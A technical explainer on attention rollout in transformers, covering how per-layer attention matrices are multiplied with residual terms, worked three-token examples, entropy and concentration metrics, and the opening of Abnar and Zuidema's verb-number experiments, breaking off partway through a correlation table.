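# End-to-end attention flow: multiplying attention matrices across transformer layers, and the metrics read from the product

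## Attention, residual connections and the question of which inputs reach an output

End-to-end attention flow estimates how much each part of a transformer's input contributes to each of its outputs. A transformer is a neural network that processes its input as a sequence of small pieces. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and the design now underlies most large language models and many image models. Its central operation, attention, lets each position in the sequence take in information from other positions. Every layer performs this operation, so the attention weights of any single layer describe only one step of many. The end-to-end estimate combines the weights of all layers into one table, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Researchers then compute summary figures from the table,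 such as the effective number of inputs behind one output.

### Tokens, heads and the attention matrix

The input is divided into tokens. In text, a token is a word or a fragment of a word. BERT, a language model from Google, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). For images, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, 2020) cut the picture into small squares and treated each square as a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 196 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT). It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence, because attention alone ignores order. The network keeps one vector for each position and updates it at every layer.

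Within a layer, the network multiplies each position's vector by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of position i's query with position j's key, divided by the square root of their length d, gives a score for how well the two match. The softmax function then turns position i's scores into positive shares with a total of 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

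Scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

These shares fill the attention matrix A, a square table in which row i gives how position i divides its attention among all positions. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) describes each row as a probability distribution over positions, so each row sums to 1. Column sums can vary. If most positions attend to the same token, that token's column sums to far more than 1, which leaves less attention for the other columns.

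A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices and therefore its own attention matrix. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention matrices for each sentence. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer so that a position could draw different kinds of information from different places at once, which the averaging in a single head inhibits.

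### One block from start to finish

A layer, or block, has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network, and each adds its result to the vector already there. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the order of operations in a modern language model, for the vector $x_i$ at position $i$, as follows.

1. A normalisation step brings the vector to a standard scale: it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift.
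2. Every head computes its attention matrix from queries and keys.
3. Every head multiplies the vector at each position j by a matrix $W_V$ to get the value of that position, then adds up the values in the proportions that row i of its attention matrix gives.
4. Another matrix, the output projection $W_O$, brings each head's sum back to the full vector length. The block adds the results of all heads together.
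5. The block adds this total to $x_i$ as it stood before normalisation.
6. A second normalisation follows.
7. The feed-forward network multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry and multiplies by another matrix. The block adds the outcome to the vector from step 5.

Leaving normalisation aside, the attention half of the block comes to

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j$$

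where h runs over the heads. The lone $x_i$ on the right is the residual connection, the path that adds a layer's input, unchanged, to its output. The feed-forward half has one too. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at a position the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and what a layer writes there persists unless a later layer removes it.

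The 2017 transformer design normalises after each residual addition, and BERT kept that order, so normalisation rescales BERT's residual path twice per layer. The image model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues normalises before each attention and feed-forward block, as do most language models since.

Only the weighted sum in step 3 carries content from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues show this by writing a head as two operations, where A mixes across positions and the product $W_O W_V$ acts on each vector independently. The feed-forward network applies the same function to each position separately. Normalisation uses the mean and spread of one position's vector, and the residual connection adds position i's existing vector back at position i. If every attention matrix were the identity, each position would attend only to itself, and its output would depend on no other token in the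 sequence. As a first approximation, a method that traces tokens across positions can therefore use just the attention matrices and the residual connections, leaving out the rest of the block.

The approximation is incomplete even within attention, because the network computes A from the same vectors that A then mixes. Token j's key enters the denominator of the softmax for row i, so changing token j can alter how position i divides its attention among all the other tokens, even if j's own share is tiny. A method that treats the attention weights from one run as fixed misses this influence.

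### Encoders, decoders and special tokens

The translation model of 2017 had two stacks of layers. In the encoder, which processes the source sentence, every position can attend to every other. In the decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time, a position sees only itself and earlier positions. The decoder enforces this with a mask: it sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so that the softmax gives them a share of exactly 0 and the attention matrix is empty above its diagonal. (The decoder also attends to the encoder's output.)

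Later models mostly kept only one stack. BERT is an encoder, and OpenAI's GPT models are decoders. Devlin and colleagues made BERT-base the same size as the first GPT for comparison, and describe the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the attention masking. A decoder learns by predicting the next token, which would be trivial if it could attend to that token. BERT's training task instead selects 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a special MASK token, and has the model predict the originals from the context on both sides.

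BERT's input contains two more special tokens. SEP marks the end of a text and the border between two texts. CLS, the classification token, comes first in every input and stands for no word. The classifier uses only the final vector at the CLS position. Dosovitskiy and colleagues adapted this design for images by putting a learned vector in front of the image patches and attaching the classifier to its final state. For such models, only one row of the end-to-end table shows which inputs reach the output. Tracing is also easier because the CLS vector starts out the same for every input, so anything in it that is specific to one sentence or picture must have arrived through attention. In a decoder, the corresponding row is the one for the last position, whose final vector determines the probabilities for the next token.

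According to Devlin and colleagues, BERT's CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of the sentence until the model is trained further on a particular task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Behrendt and colleagues showing that other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful information that the CLS vector discards. A trace that ends at CLS covers what could reach the classifier, which may be much less than the model has computed about its input.

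### Why one layer's attention does not answer the question

In the first layer, attention to position j is attention to the token at position j, because the position holds nothing else yet. After that layer, the position holds a mixture of information from several tokens. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) describes an attention weight as governing how important another token is for producing the current token's *next* representation. The weight therefore covers only one layer's step and doesn't show which tokens the mixture came from.

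*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) uses the fragment "the key to the cabinets" as an example of a task where the model must predict whether the missing verb is singular or plural. Suppose that in layer 1 the position of the missing verb attends strongly to "key", and that in layer 2 CLS attends strongly to the verb's position. The layer 2 attention matrix would show almost no weight from CLS to "key", although information about "key" has reached CLS through the verb's position. Conversely, a large weight on the position of "key" in a late layer may carry mostly information that this position has collected from other words. To convert weights on positions into weights on input tokens, one has to multiply the weights along each route back through the layers and sum over all routes. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022)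 shows that this is equivalent to multiplying the layers' matrices.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT-base on 408 examples from a corpus of paraphrases, with an average length of 58 tokens. For each position and layer, they computed how sensitive the vector was to small changes in each input token (the size of the gradient) and divided by the total over all tokens, so that the contributions sum to 1. The median contribution of a position's own input token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the first three layers, a position's own token was always the largest single contributor. Another token contributed more at 18% of positions by layer 6, and at 30% in the last two layers.

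In the same experiments, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the final vectors back to the input vectors, then looked up the nearest input token in the same example. This recovered the right token 93% of the time. That is compatible with the token's share of only 10.7%, because the lookup only has to pick one token out of a few dozen. With 58 tokens, an even split would give each about 1.7%, and 10.7% is about six times that. The residual connection probably contributes to this, since every layer uses it to add a position's previous vector to its new one. But a vector from which the original word can be recovered can still come mostly from other words, and a plot of late-layer attention labelled with the input words doesn't show this. Brunner and colleagues list a number of earlier papers that drew such plots, or that added up the attention a position received over all layers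 as though its content had stayed the same.

### Routes and dependence

A claim about routes concerns how much of the content at an output position could have come from a given token, judging by the attention weights. It is easily confused with a claim about dependence, which is that the output would change if the token were different. Importance scores are faithful if they match what the model actually uses to produce its output, so faithfulness is a matter of dependence.

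A route from an input to an output does not guarantee that the output depends on the input, but without a route it cannot. For example, a decoder's vector at position 3 cannot depend on token 7. In an encoder, every input has a route to every output from the first layer on, because softmax weights are always positive. The inputs can therefore be distinguished only by the sizes of the weights, not by whether a route exists.

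Those sizes can mislead because an attention weight multiplies a vector and, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, the weight alone doesn't account for how large that vector is. A token with an attention weight of 0.6 contributes almost nothing if the value and output projections shrink its vector almost to zero. Later layers can also cancel or leave unused what an earlier layer added.

Brunner and colleagues found a further problem with long inputs. A head's output is the product AT, where T has one row for each token (its vector after $W_V$ and $W_O$). The rank of T cannot exceed the width of the head, which is 64 in BERT-base. Once the input has more than 64 tokens, some rows of T are linear combinations of others, so adding a nonzero matrix Ã with ÃT = 0 to A leaves the output unchanged. Requiring the altered weights to stay positive and each row to sum to 1 removes one degree of freedom,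 but with 128 tokens, each row of weights can still change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the output. The recorded weights are still the ones the head computed, but part of what they show may have no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which subtracts that part. In their BERT data, it differed more from the raw weights as inputs got longer.

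Testing whether an output depends on an input requires an intervention. Abnar and Zuidema used blank-out, which replaces each input token in turn with an "unknown word" symbol and records how much the predicted probability of the correct class changes. Ferrando and colleagues also describe activation patching, which replaces an internal vector with one from a run on a different input and checks how the prediction changes. These tests also have faults. A sentence with a blanked-out token is unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change partly because the input is unfamiliar. If two words carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing even though the model uses both. Other components sometimes compensate for one that an experimenter has disabled.

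Raw attention weights have done poorly in such checks. Brunner and colleagues recount that Jain and Wallace found only a weak to moderate correlation between attention and gradients, and that Serrano and Smith could change a model's decision faster by deleting the weights that gradients ranked highest than by deleting the largest weights. Both studies used recurrent networks with a single layer of attention, so mixing across layers cannot explain their results. In transformers, that mixing is an additional problem. Ferrando and colleagues report that methods that multiply better per-layer scores through the layers, instead of raw weights, have shown strong faithfulness on classification benchmarks compared with gradients and input removal. They add that the multiplication step has been criticized for its simplistic assumptions.

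## The computation and its metrics, worked on three tokens

The layer-by-layer multiplication is the same for any choice of per-layer scores. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout, which uses the simplest choice, the raw attention weights. It needs one forward pass and no gradients. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout gives the same result for a given input whichever output class one wants to explain, because it uses only the attention scores.

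### From attention weights to one matrix

For an input of n tokens and a model with L layers of H heads each, the procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model once and keep the attention matrix of every head in every layer.
2. In each layer ℓ, average the matrices of all heads, entry by entry: $A^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h A^{(\ell,h)}$.
3. Add the residual connection by forming the layer matrix $M^{(\ell)} = (1-\alpha)I + \alpha A^{(\ell)}$. Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and α is the attention share, the weight that goes to attention.
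4. Multiply the layer matrices with the last layer leftmost: $R = M^{(L)} M^{(L-1)} \cdots M^{(1)}$.

The result is the rollout matrix R. Its entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of output position i traced to input token j.

Standard rollout sets α to 1/2. Abnar and Zuidema start from a simplified layer that adds the attention-weighted vectors AV to its input V, which gives (I + A)V. Each row of I + A sums to 2, so they divide by 2. The 1/2 therefore comes from this normalisation, not from measuring how much attention contributes in a real model.

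Every row of R sums to 1. Each row of a layer matrix sums to 1 because it mixes two rows that each sum to 1. Row i of a product such as $M^{(2)}M^{(1)}$ is a weighted average of the rows of $M^{(1)}$, with weights from row i of $M^{(2)}$, so it also sums to 1. The same holds for any number of layers.

Some papers leave out the division by 2. Chefer and colleagues use I + A for each layer, as do Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*. The rows of the product then sum to $2^L$, or 4,096 for a 12-layer model. All entries grow by the same factor, so the ranking of the tokens stays the same. Entropies and sums of squares do change, so one has to divide the entries by $2^L$ to restore the shares before computing them.

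### Two layers by hand

Take three tokens and two layers, with these head averages:

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 1, all three positions attend mostly to token 2. In layer 2, positions 1 and 3 attend mostly to position 3, while position 2 attends mostly to itself. With α = 1/2, the layer matrices are

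$$M^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

and their product is

$$R = M^{(2)}M^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.395 & 0.36 & 0.245 \\ 0.11 & 0.78 & 0.11 \\ 0.145 & 0.36 & 0.495 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without the residual term (α = 1), the product is

$$A^{(2)}A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.64 & 0.18 \\ 0.14 & 0.72 & 0.14 \\ 0.18 & 0.64 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}$$

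The second product shows the problem with reading a single layer. In layer 2, position 1 gives 0.6 of its attention to position 3 and only 0.2 to position 2. But position 3 had already taken 0.6 of its content from token 2, so tracing the weights back to the input gives token 2 a 0.64 share of output 1 and token 3 a 0.18 share.

Outputs 1 and 3 have identical rows in this product because they attend identically in layer 2. With the residual term, each keeps part of its own earlier vector, so the two rows differ. The largest entry in output 1's row is now the one for its own token, which rises from 0.18 to 0.395. Both calculations use the same attention weights, so the change in output 1's top-ranked token comes entirely from the choice of α.

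### An entry as a sum over paths

A path from output 1 to token 3 goes back through one of three positions after layer 1, and its weight is the product of the two steps. The entry $R_{13}$ adds up all three paths:

$$R_{13} = 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.06 + 0.005 + 0.18 = 0.245$$

Nearly three quarters of the total comes from the last path, on which token 3 stays mostly at its own position in layer 1 and position 1 picks it up in layer 2. In general,

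$$R_{ij} = \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} M^{(L)}_{i\,k_{L-1}} \cdots M^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1}\, M^{(1)}_{k_1 j}$$

where each k runs over all n positions. That makes $n^{L-1}$ paths for each pair of output and input. For a 58-token sentence in a 12-layer model the number is about 2.5 × 10¹⁹, and matrix multiplication adds them all up without listing them.

All the weights are zero or positive, so the contributions of different paths can only add up. In the model itself, one path from a token may push the prediction towards a class while another pushes it away. Chefer and colleagues object that rollout gives such a token a high score when its contributions should have cancelled.

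One can also sort the paths by how often they use attention. At each layer, a path either takes the residual connection or takes an attention step, which gives $2^L$ kinds of route. In the example there are four, with equal weight:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(I + A^{(1)} + A^{(2)} + A^{(2)}A^{(1)}\right)$$

For the first row, the four terms are (1, 0, 0), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.18, 0.64, 0.18). Their mean is (0.395, 0.36, 0.245), as before. In a model of L layers, routes with exactly k attention steps have a total weight of $\binom{L}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{L-k}$. For 12 layers and α = 1/2, routes with four to eight attention steps have 85% of the weight, and routes with three or fewer have 7%.

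Liang and colleagues suspected that routes with many attention steps make the rollout maps of different texts look alike. Using several language models, they computed separate maps for routes with one, two and three steps. They trained an image classifier to recognise which text a map came from, then tested it on maps from a model it had not seen. For Qwen2-1.5B, the classifier identified 27.9% of the texts from full rollout maps and 76.5% from maps of three-step routes. In several other settings, it identified more than 90% from maps of one-step routes. Much of what distinguishes the texts therefore seems to lie in routes that rollout gives little weight. The experiment doesn't test whether the models rely on those routes to make predictions.

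### What the computation costs

Abnar and Zuidema give the amount of computation for rollout as the number of layers times n². That figure is right for a single output, where one multiplies the output's row of the last layer's matrix by the next matrix down, then the next, using n² multiplications each time. Computing the full matrix R by ordinary matrix multiplication takes about n³ per layer. For an image model with 197 tokens and 12 layers, one row takes about 0.4 million multiplications and all of R takes about 84 million. A modern processor does either in a fraction of a second.

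With long inputs, memory becomes the larger problem. At 10,000 tokens, one attention matrix has 100 million entries and takes 400 megabytes at four bytes per entry. Fast implementations of attention avoid storing this matrix, so a user who wants rollout has to switch to a slower one. Averaging the heads as soon as a layer has finished leaves one matrix per layer. A user who wants the whole of R can also build it during the run, multiplying each new layer matrix onto the product so far and then deleting that layer matrix. Computing a single row takes less arithmetic, but the computation starts from the last layer, so all the layer matrices have to stay in memory until the run is over.

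### Multiplication order in code

Matrix multiplication depends on order, and reversing the layers is an easy mistake to make. In the example, the reversed product is

$$M^{(1)}M^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.40 & 0.31 & 0.29 \\ 0.125 & 0.73 & 0.145 \\ 0.15 & 0.31 & 0.54 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its rows also sum to 1 and its numbers look plausible, so checking the row sums won't reveal the mistake. Without the residual term, the error is larger. The first row becomes (0.20, 0.44, 0.36) instead of (0.18, 0.64, 0.18), which doubles the share of token 3.

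Published code differs in the order of multiplication. PyHealth, an open-source library for machine learning on health data, starts from the identity matrix and multiplies each new layer onto the left of the running product. InterpretDL, a library for explaining neural networks, does the same, with code adapted from Abnar and Zuidema's. *AttentionRollout* in PnPXAI, another library of explanation methods, multiplies each new layer onto the right, which reverses the product unless the list of attention matrices begins with the last layer.

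The rollout formula in Chefer and colleagues' paper can lead to the same mistake. It puts block 1 leftmost, and the paper numbers layers backwards from the output. The formula is right if the blocks follow that numbering, but a programmer who copies it and counts layers from the input, as most people do, will multiply the matrices in reverse order.

A small test shows whether a library multiplies the layers in the correct order. In the last of two layers, position 1 attends only to position 2. In the first layer, position 2 attends only to token 3. Every other row in both layers attends only to its own position. At α = 1/2, the entry in row 1, column 3 is 0.25 in the correct R and 0 in the reversed product.

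Default settings can also change the result. PnPXAI takes the smallest weight over the heads instead of the mean, sets the lowest 90% of the resulting entries to zero, adds the identity with equal weight and divides each row by its sum. If the surviving attention weights in a row add up to s, the residual connection gets a share of 1/(1 + s). A row whose surviving weights add up to 0.25 has a residual share of 0.8, and a row with no surviving weights traces only to itself. Because the attention share varies from row to row, the output isn't comparable with standard rollout even when the order is right.

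### Input diversity and flow entropy

R has n² entries, too many to read for any real input, so researchers summarize it with a few metrics, which have no standard names. *Mitigating Attention Localization in Small Scale* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses "attention entropy" for the mean entropy of the rows of one attention matrix. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) uses the same term for that mean divided by the logarithm of the number of image patches. Lee and colleagues also define an "indirect entropy" over paths of several steps, but it is not an end-to-end measure because the paths repeat the attention of a single layer and never pass from one layer to the next. "Input diversity", "output concentration", "bottleneck token" and "flow entropy" are also informal names, and a value reported under any of these terms can't be interpreted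 without its formula.

Two of the four build on the entropy of a row of R:

$$H(R_i) = -\sum_j R_{ij} \ln R_{ij}$$

It is 0 when a single token has the whole row and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all tokens have equal shares. Input diversity turns the entropy into a number of tokens:

$$D_i = \exp\big(H(R_i)\big)$$

If four tokens have a quarter each and the others have nothing, the input diversity is 4. With unequal shares, it can fall between whole numbers, which is why it is called an effective number. Row 1 of the example has an entropy of 1.079 and an input diversity of 2.94, so output 1 draws on its three tokens almost evenly. Without the residual term, the entropy is 0.903 and the diversity 2.47, because token 2 has most of the row's weight.

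The residual term can lower diversity. It reduces output 2's diversity from 2.20 to 1.97, because output 2 already traces mostly to its own token and the residual connection adds to that share.

Flow entropy summarises all the rows in one number. It is the mean of their entropies, divided by the maximum:

$$F = \frac{1}{n \ln n} \sum_i H(R_i)$$

A value of 0 means each output traces to a single token, and 1 means each output traces equally to all tokens. The example gives 0.84 with the residual term and 0.79 without it. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers* applies the same formula to the attention matrices of individual heads, leaving out the other layers.

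Other effective numbers are in use. One is the inverse of the sum of squares, $1/\sum_j R_{ij}^2$, which ecologists know as the inverse Simpson index. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, uses it to count how many different classes the patches of an image vote for. In an image model without attention, where every patch votes alone, he often found effective counts above 50 for one image. Another option is to report the largest entry of the row or its inverse. For output 1, the three versions give:

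| Effective number of inputs behind output 1 | With residual term | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential of the entropy | 2.94 | 2.47 |
| Inverse of the sum of squares | 2.89 | 2.11 |
| Inverse of the largest entry | 2.53 | 1.56 |

All three measures equal k when k tokens split the row equally. When the shares are unequal, the exponential of the entropy is the highest. The inverse of the sum of squares is lower because squaring gives small shares less influence, and the inverse of the largest entry is the lowest because it ignores every token but the top one. The choice matters most for long inputs, where thousands of tiny shares can make up a large part of a row, and only the entropy measure counts much of that part.

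None of these numbers depends on which tokens have the large shares. A row of (0.36, 0.395, 0.245) has the same diversity as row 1 of the example, although a different token has the largest share. They also don't measure how far away the tokens are, so *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers* measures attention distance separately.

A head can have low attention entropy and still barely affect the prediction. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. On a task where the target was one variable times a second, plus a third, two of the three heads in the first layer had a normalised entropy of 0.22. Disabling one of them changed the predictions about five times as much as disabling any other head at any layer, while disabling the other had almost no effect. These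 entropies were measured on single heads, but flow entropy is also computed from attention weights alone, so there is no reason to expect it to be better at finding what a model depends on.

### Output concentration

Input diversity describes the inputs behind one output. To see which inputs the outputs share, one averages the rows of R, which gives the column profile:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_{ij}$$

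Since the rows sum to 1, the entries of v do too, and $v_j$ is the share of all outputs traced to token j. In the example, v is (0.22, 0.50, 0.28). Without the residual term it is (0.17, 0.67, 0.17). Output concentration is the sum of the squared entries:

$$C = \sum_j v_j^2$$

C ranges from 1/n, when the outputs as a group draw equally on all inputs, to 1, when they all trace to the same input token. In this example, C is 0.38 with the residual term and 0.50 without it, and the minimum for three tokens is 0.33. The inverse, 1/C, is the effective number of inputs the outputs draw on as a group, which is 2.7 with the residual term and 2.0 without it.

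Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, rank input variables by the column sums of R. These sums equal n times v, so they give the same ranking as v. Their model averages the final vectors of all positions before making a prediction, so every row of R counts equally and the column profile is the natural summary. For a BERT classifier, the CLS row is still the right summary, because the column profile would include many outputs that never reach the classifier.

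Some people compute concentration for each row and then take the mean, which can differ greatly from C. If each output traces only to its own token, R is the identity matrix. Every row is then as concentrated as possible, so the mean row concentration is 1, but the outputs as a group use all the inputs equally, so C is 1/n. In the worked example, the mean row concentration is 0.46, and the concentration of the column profile is 0.38. Without the residual term, both are 0.50 because the rows are almost the same.

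The gap between the two is informative, because it equals the mean squared distance of the rows from their average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_j R_{ij}^2 - \sum_j v_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_j (R_{ij}-v_j)^2$$

A gap of zero means that all outputs have the same row, and R then holds no information about which output used which input. (The Dobrushin coefficient, another measure of how far rows differ, looks at the most distant pair of rows instead of the average.)

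### Bottleneck tokens

A bottleneck is a place inside the network where many paths meet. To look for one just after layer ℓ, multiply only the layers above that point. The product shows how each output divides over the token positions there, and the mean of each column is the pass-through mass of that position:

$$p^{(\ell)}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(M^{(L)} M^{(L-1)} \cdots M^{(\ell+1)}\right)_{ik}$$

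A bottleneck token is a position with an unusually large pass-through mass at some layer. There is no agreed threshold, but an obvious baseline is 1/n, the value when all n positions carry the same amount.

In the example, only layer 2 lies above layer 1, so the pass-through masses after layer 1 are the column means of $M^{(2)}$, which are 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40. Position 3 carries the most and is a weak bottleneck, at 1.2 times the even share. Tracing the mass back to the input, however, gives token 2 the most, 0.50, and token 3 only 0.28.

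The first layer explains the difference. Position 3 carries 0.40, of which 30% came from token 2, contributing 0.12. Position 2 carries 0.33, of which 90% came from token 2, contributing another 0.30. Position 1 adds 0.08, bringing the total to 0.50. Token 2's large share comes through all three positions, while the 0.40 at position 3 is only the share of content located there halfway through.

The contrast is sharper without the residual term, because position 3 carries 0.47 after layer 1 but only 0.17 of the outputs trace to token 3.

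Finding a bottleneck inside the network requires the separate layer matrices, because different layers can have the same end-to-end product. In the second case, R is $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$. Another network could have the same R if each position in its first layer attended only to itself and its second layer had the whole product as its attention matrix. (Softmax can approximate a layer without mixing arbitrarily closely.) The two networks would then have the same input diversity, flow entropy and output concentration. But after layer 1, position 3 carries 0.47 in the first network and 0.17 in the second, where position 2 carries 0.67.

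Finding the masses for every layer takes little compute. The calculation starts with a row of n entries, each 1/n, and multiplies it by the last layer's matrix, then by the one before it, and so on. Each step gives the pass-through masses one layer further down, and the final step gives the column profile, which is the pass-through mass at the input. For a classifier that reads only CLS, the starting row instead has 1 at the CLS position and 0 elsewhere. If position 1 were the CLS token in the example, the masses after layer 1 would be 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and position 3 would no longer have the largest mass.

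The residual connection also contributes to these figures. At α = 1/2, half of each position's vector in layer 2 comes from the same position one layer earlier, whatever the attention pattern. This accounts for 0.17 of the 0.40 at position 3. The positions receive the remaining 0.23 from position 3 through attention, compared with 0.17 from position 2 and 0.10 from position 1. These smaller figures may be better for studying where tokens exchange information.

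### Averaging and normalising entropies

Researchers usually want a single number for many texts, and the result depends on whether they average before or after taking the entropy. Suppose that output 1 traces entirely to token 1 in one text and entirely to token 2 in another. The input diversity is 1 in both texts, but averaging the two matrices first gives the row (0.5, 0.5, 0) and a diversity of 2.

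The error is always an overestimate because entropy is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the entropy of averaged rows is at least as large as the average of their entropies, and the two are equal only if the rows are identical. Gupta and colleagues warn against averaging attention matrices over samples first, and compute the entropy of each row in each sample before taking the mean. Averaging over outputs also raises the entropy. In the worked example, the column profile has a normalised entropy of 0.94, while the flow entropy is 0.84.

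Averaging the heads before computing entropy is legitimate if the goal is to describe the average. *EMAformer* (2025), on a transformer for time-series forecasting, does this to measure how widely a layer as a whole spreads its attention. Rollout also averages the heads before multiplying the matrices across layers, so flow entropy includes the effect of averaging.

For a whole dataset, Biccari and colleagues compute R for each input and then average the matrices. Averaging each layer's attention over the dataset before multiplying would give a different result, because the product would include paths that follow one input through the upper layers and another through the lower ones. Their average makes sense because each token position in their model always holds the same variable. In ordinary text, position 5 can hold a different word in each sentence, so an average over sentences can only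 describe positions.

Averaging attention matrices can add or remove a property. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) tests whether trained models meet the condition under which a bound on the difference between rows becomes an equality. In the image model ViT-B/16, the matrix averaged over inputs meets the condition at layers 7 to 11, although 27% to 88% of individual images fail it at those layers. At layer 8 of the language model RoBERTa, 509 of 512 sequences meet the condition, but their averaged matrix does not.

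Longer texts can also have higher entropies simply because they have more tokens, since the maximum entropy for n tokens is ln n. Gupta and colleagues compared a dataset with 4 tokens per sample to one with 35, for which the maximum is 2.6 times as high. They divided each entropy by its maximum to make the values comparable.

This division also makes the result independent of the logarithm's base. *EMAformer* gives the maximum for seven channels as log 7 ≈ 2.81, which is the logarithm to base 2. The natural logarithm of 7 is 1.95. Putting 2.81 into the formula for input diversity, which uses base e, would give 16.6 effective channels out of seven. The exponential must have the same base as the logarithm, and 2 to the power of 2.81 is about 7.

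In a decoder, the maximum entropy differs even between rows of the same matrix, because position i can see only i tokens. If the tenth position in a text of 100 tokens spreads its attention evenly over the ten tokens it can see, its entropy is ln 10. Dividing that by ln 100 gives 0.5, which looks like moderate concentration, while dividing by ln 10 gives 1. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides by the log of the number of visible tokens to sort the tokens in a language model's answers by how widely each one spreads its attention. It also ranks tokens only against others in the same answer, which avoids comparisons between answers of different lengths. The first position must be excluded because it can see only itself, so its maximum entropy is ln 1 = 0.

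Normalised entropy still depends on the length of the text. An output that draws equally on four tokens has a normalised entropy of 1 if the text has 4 tokens and 0.39 if it has 35, but its input diversity is 4 in both cases. Input diversity is therefore the better measure of how many tokens an output uses, and normalised entropy is the better measure of how close it comes to using all of them.

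## A six-layer verb-number model: the first test, and the maximum-flow method

Abnar and Zuidema first tested rollout on a small transformer they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They also tested a second method, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from an input token to an output. They named this method attention flow, but "maximum-flow method" is less ambiguous.

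### The verb-number task

The task comes from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), in which Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg made about 1.35 million examples by cutting Wikipedia sentences off before a present-tense verb. In "the keys to the cabinet", "cabinet" is an attractor, a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. The task suits a test of importance scores because the word that should decide the answer is known in advance.

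Abnar and Zuidema's model has six layers of eight heads, vectors of 128 numbers and no causal mask. A classifier reads the answer from the CLS position and is right 96% of the time. Most of the examples are easy, which makes this accuracy less impressive. In Linzen and colleagues' data, always answering "singular" is right 68% of the time. A recurrent network given only the common nouns of each sentence had an error rate of 4.2%, compared with 0.83% for one given every word. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the error rate was 46% for the nouns-only network and about 6% for the full network.

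Abnar and Zuidema give only an overall accuracy, which is close to that of the nouns-only network. Their transformer may therefore rely on the sequence of nouns more than on grammar. If so, a high importance score for an attractor would accurately describe the model, even though the attractor should be irrelevant.

### Agreement with blank-out and gradients

Abnar and Zuidema took their reference scores from blank-out, which needs one run of the model for each replaced token and one for the original sentence. They also computed input gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a token's vector.

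They then compared the reference scores with the attention scores in the CLS row for 2,000 test sentences. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the tokens in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the average correlations when the trace starts from CLS after layer 1, 3 or 6.

| | Blank-out, layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Gradients, layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
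|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
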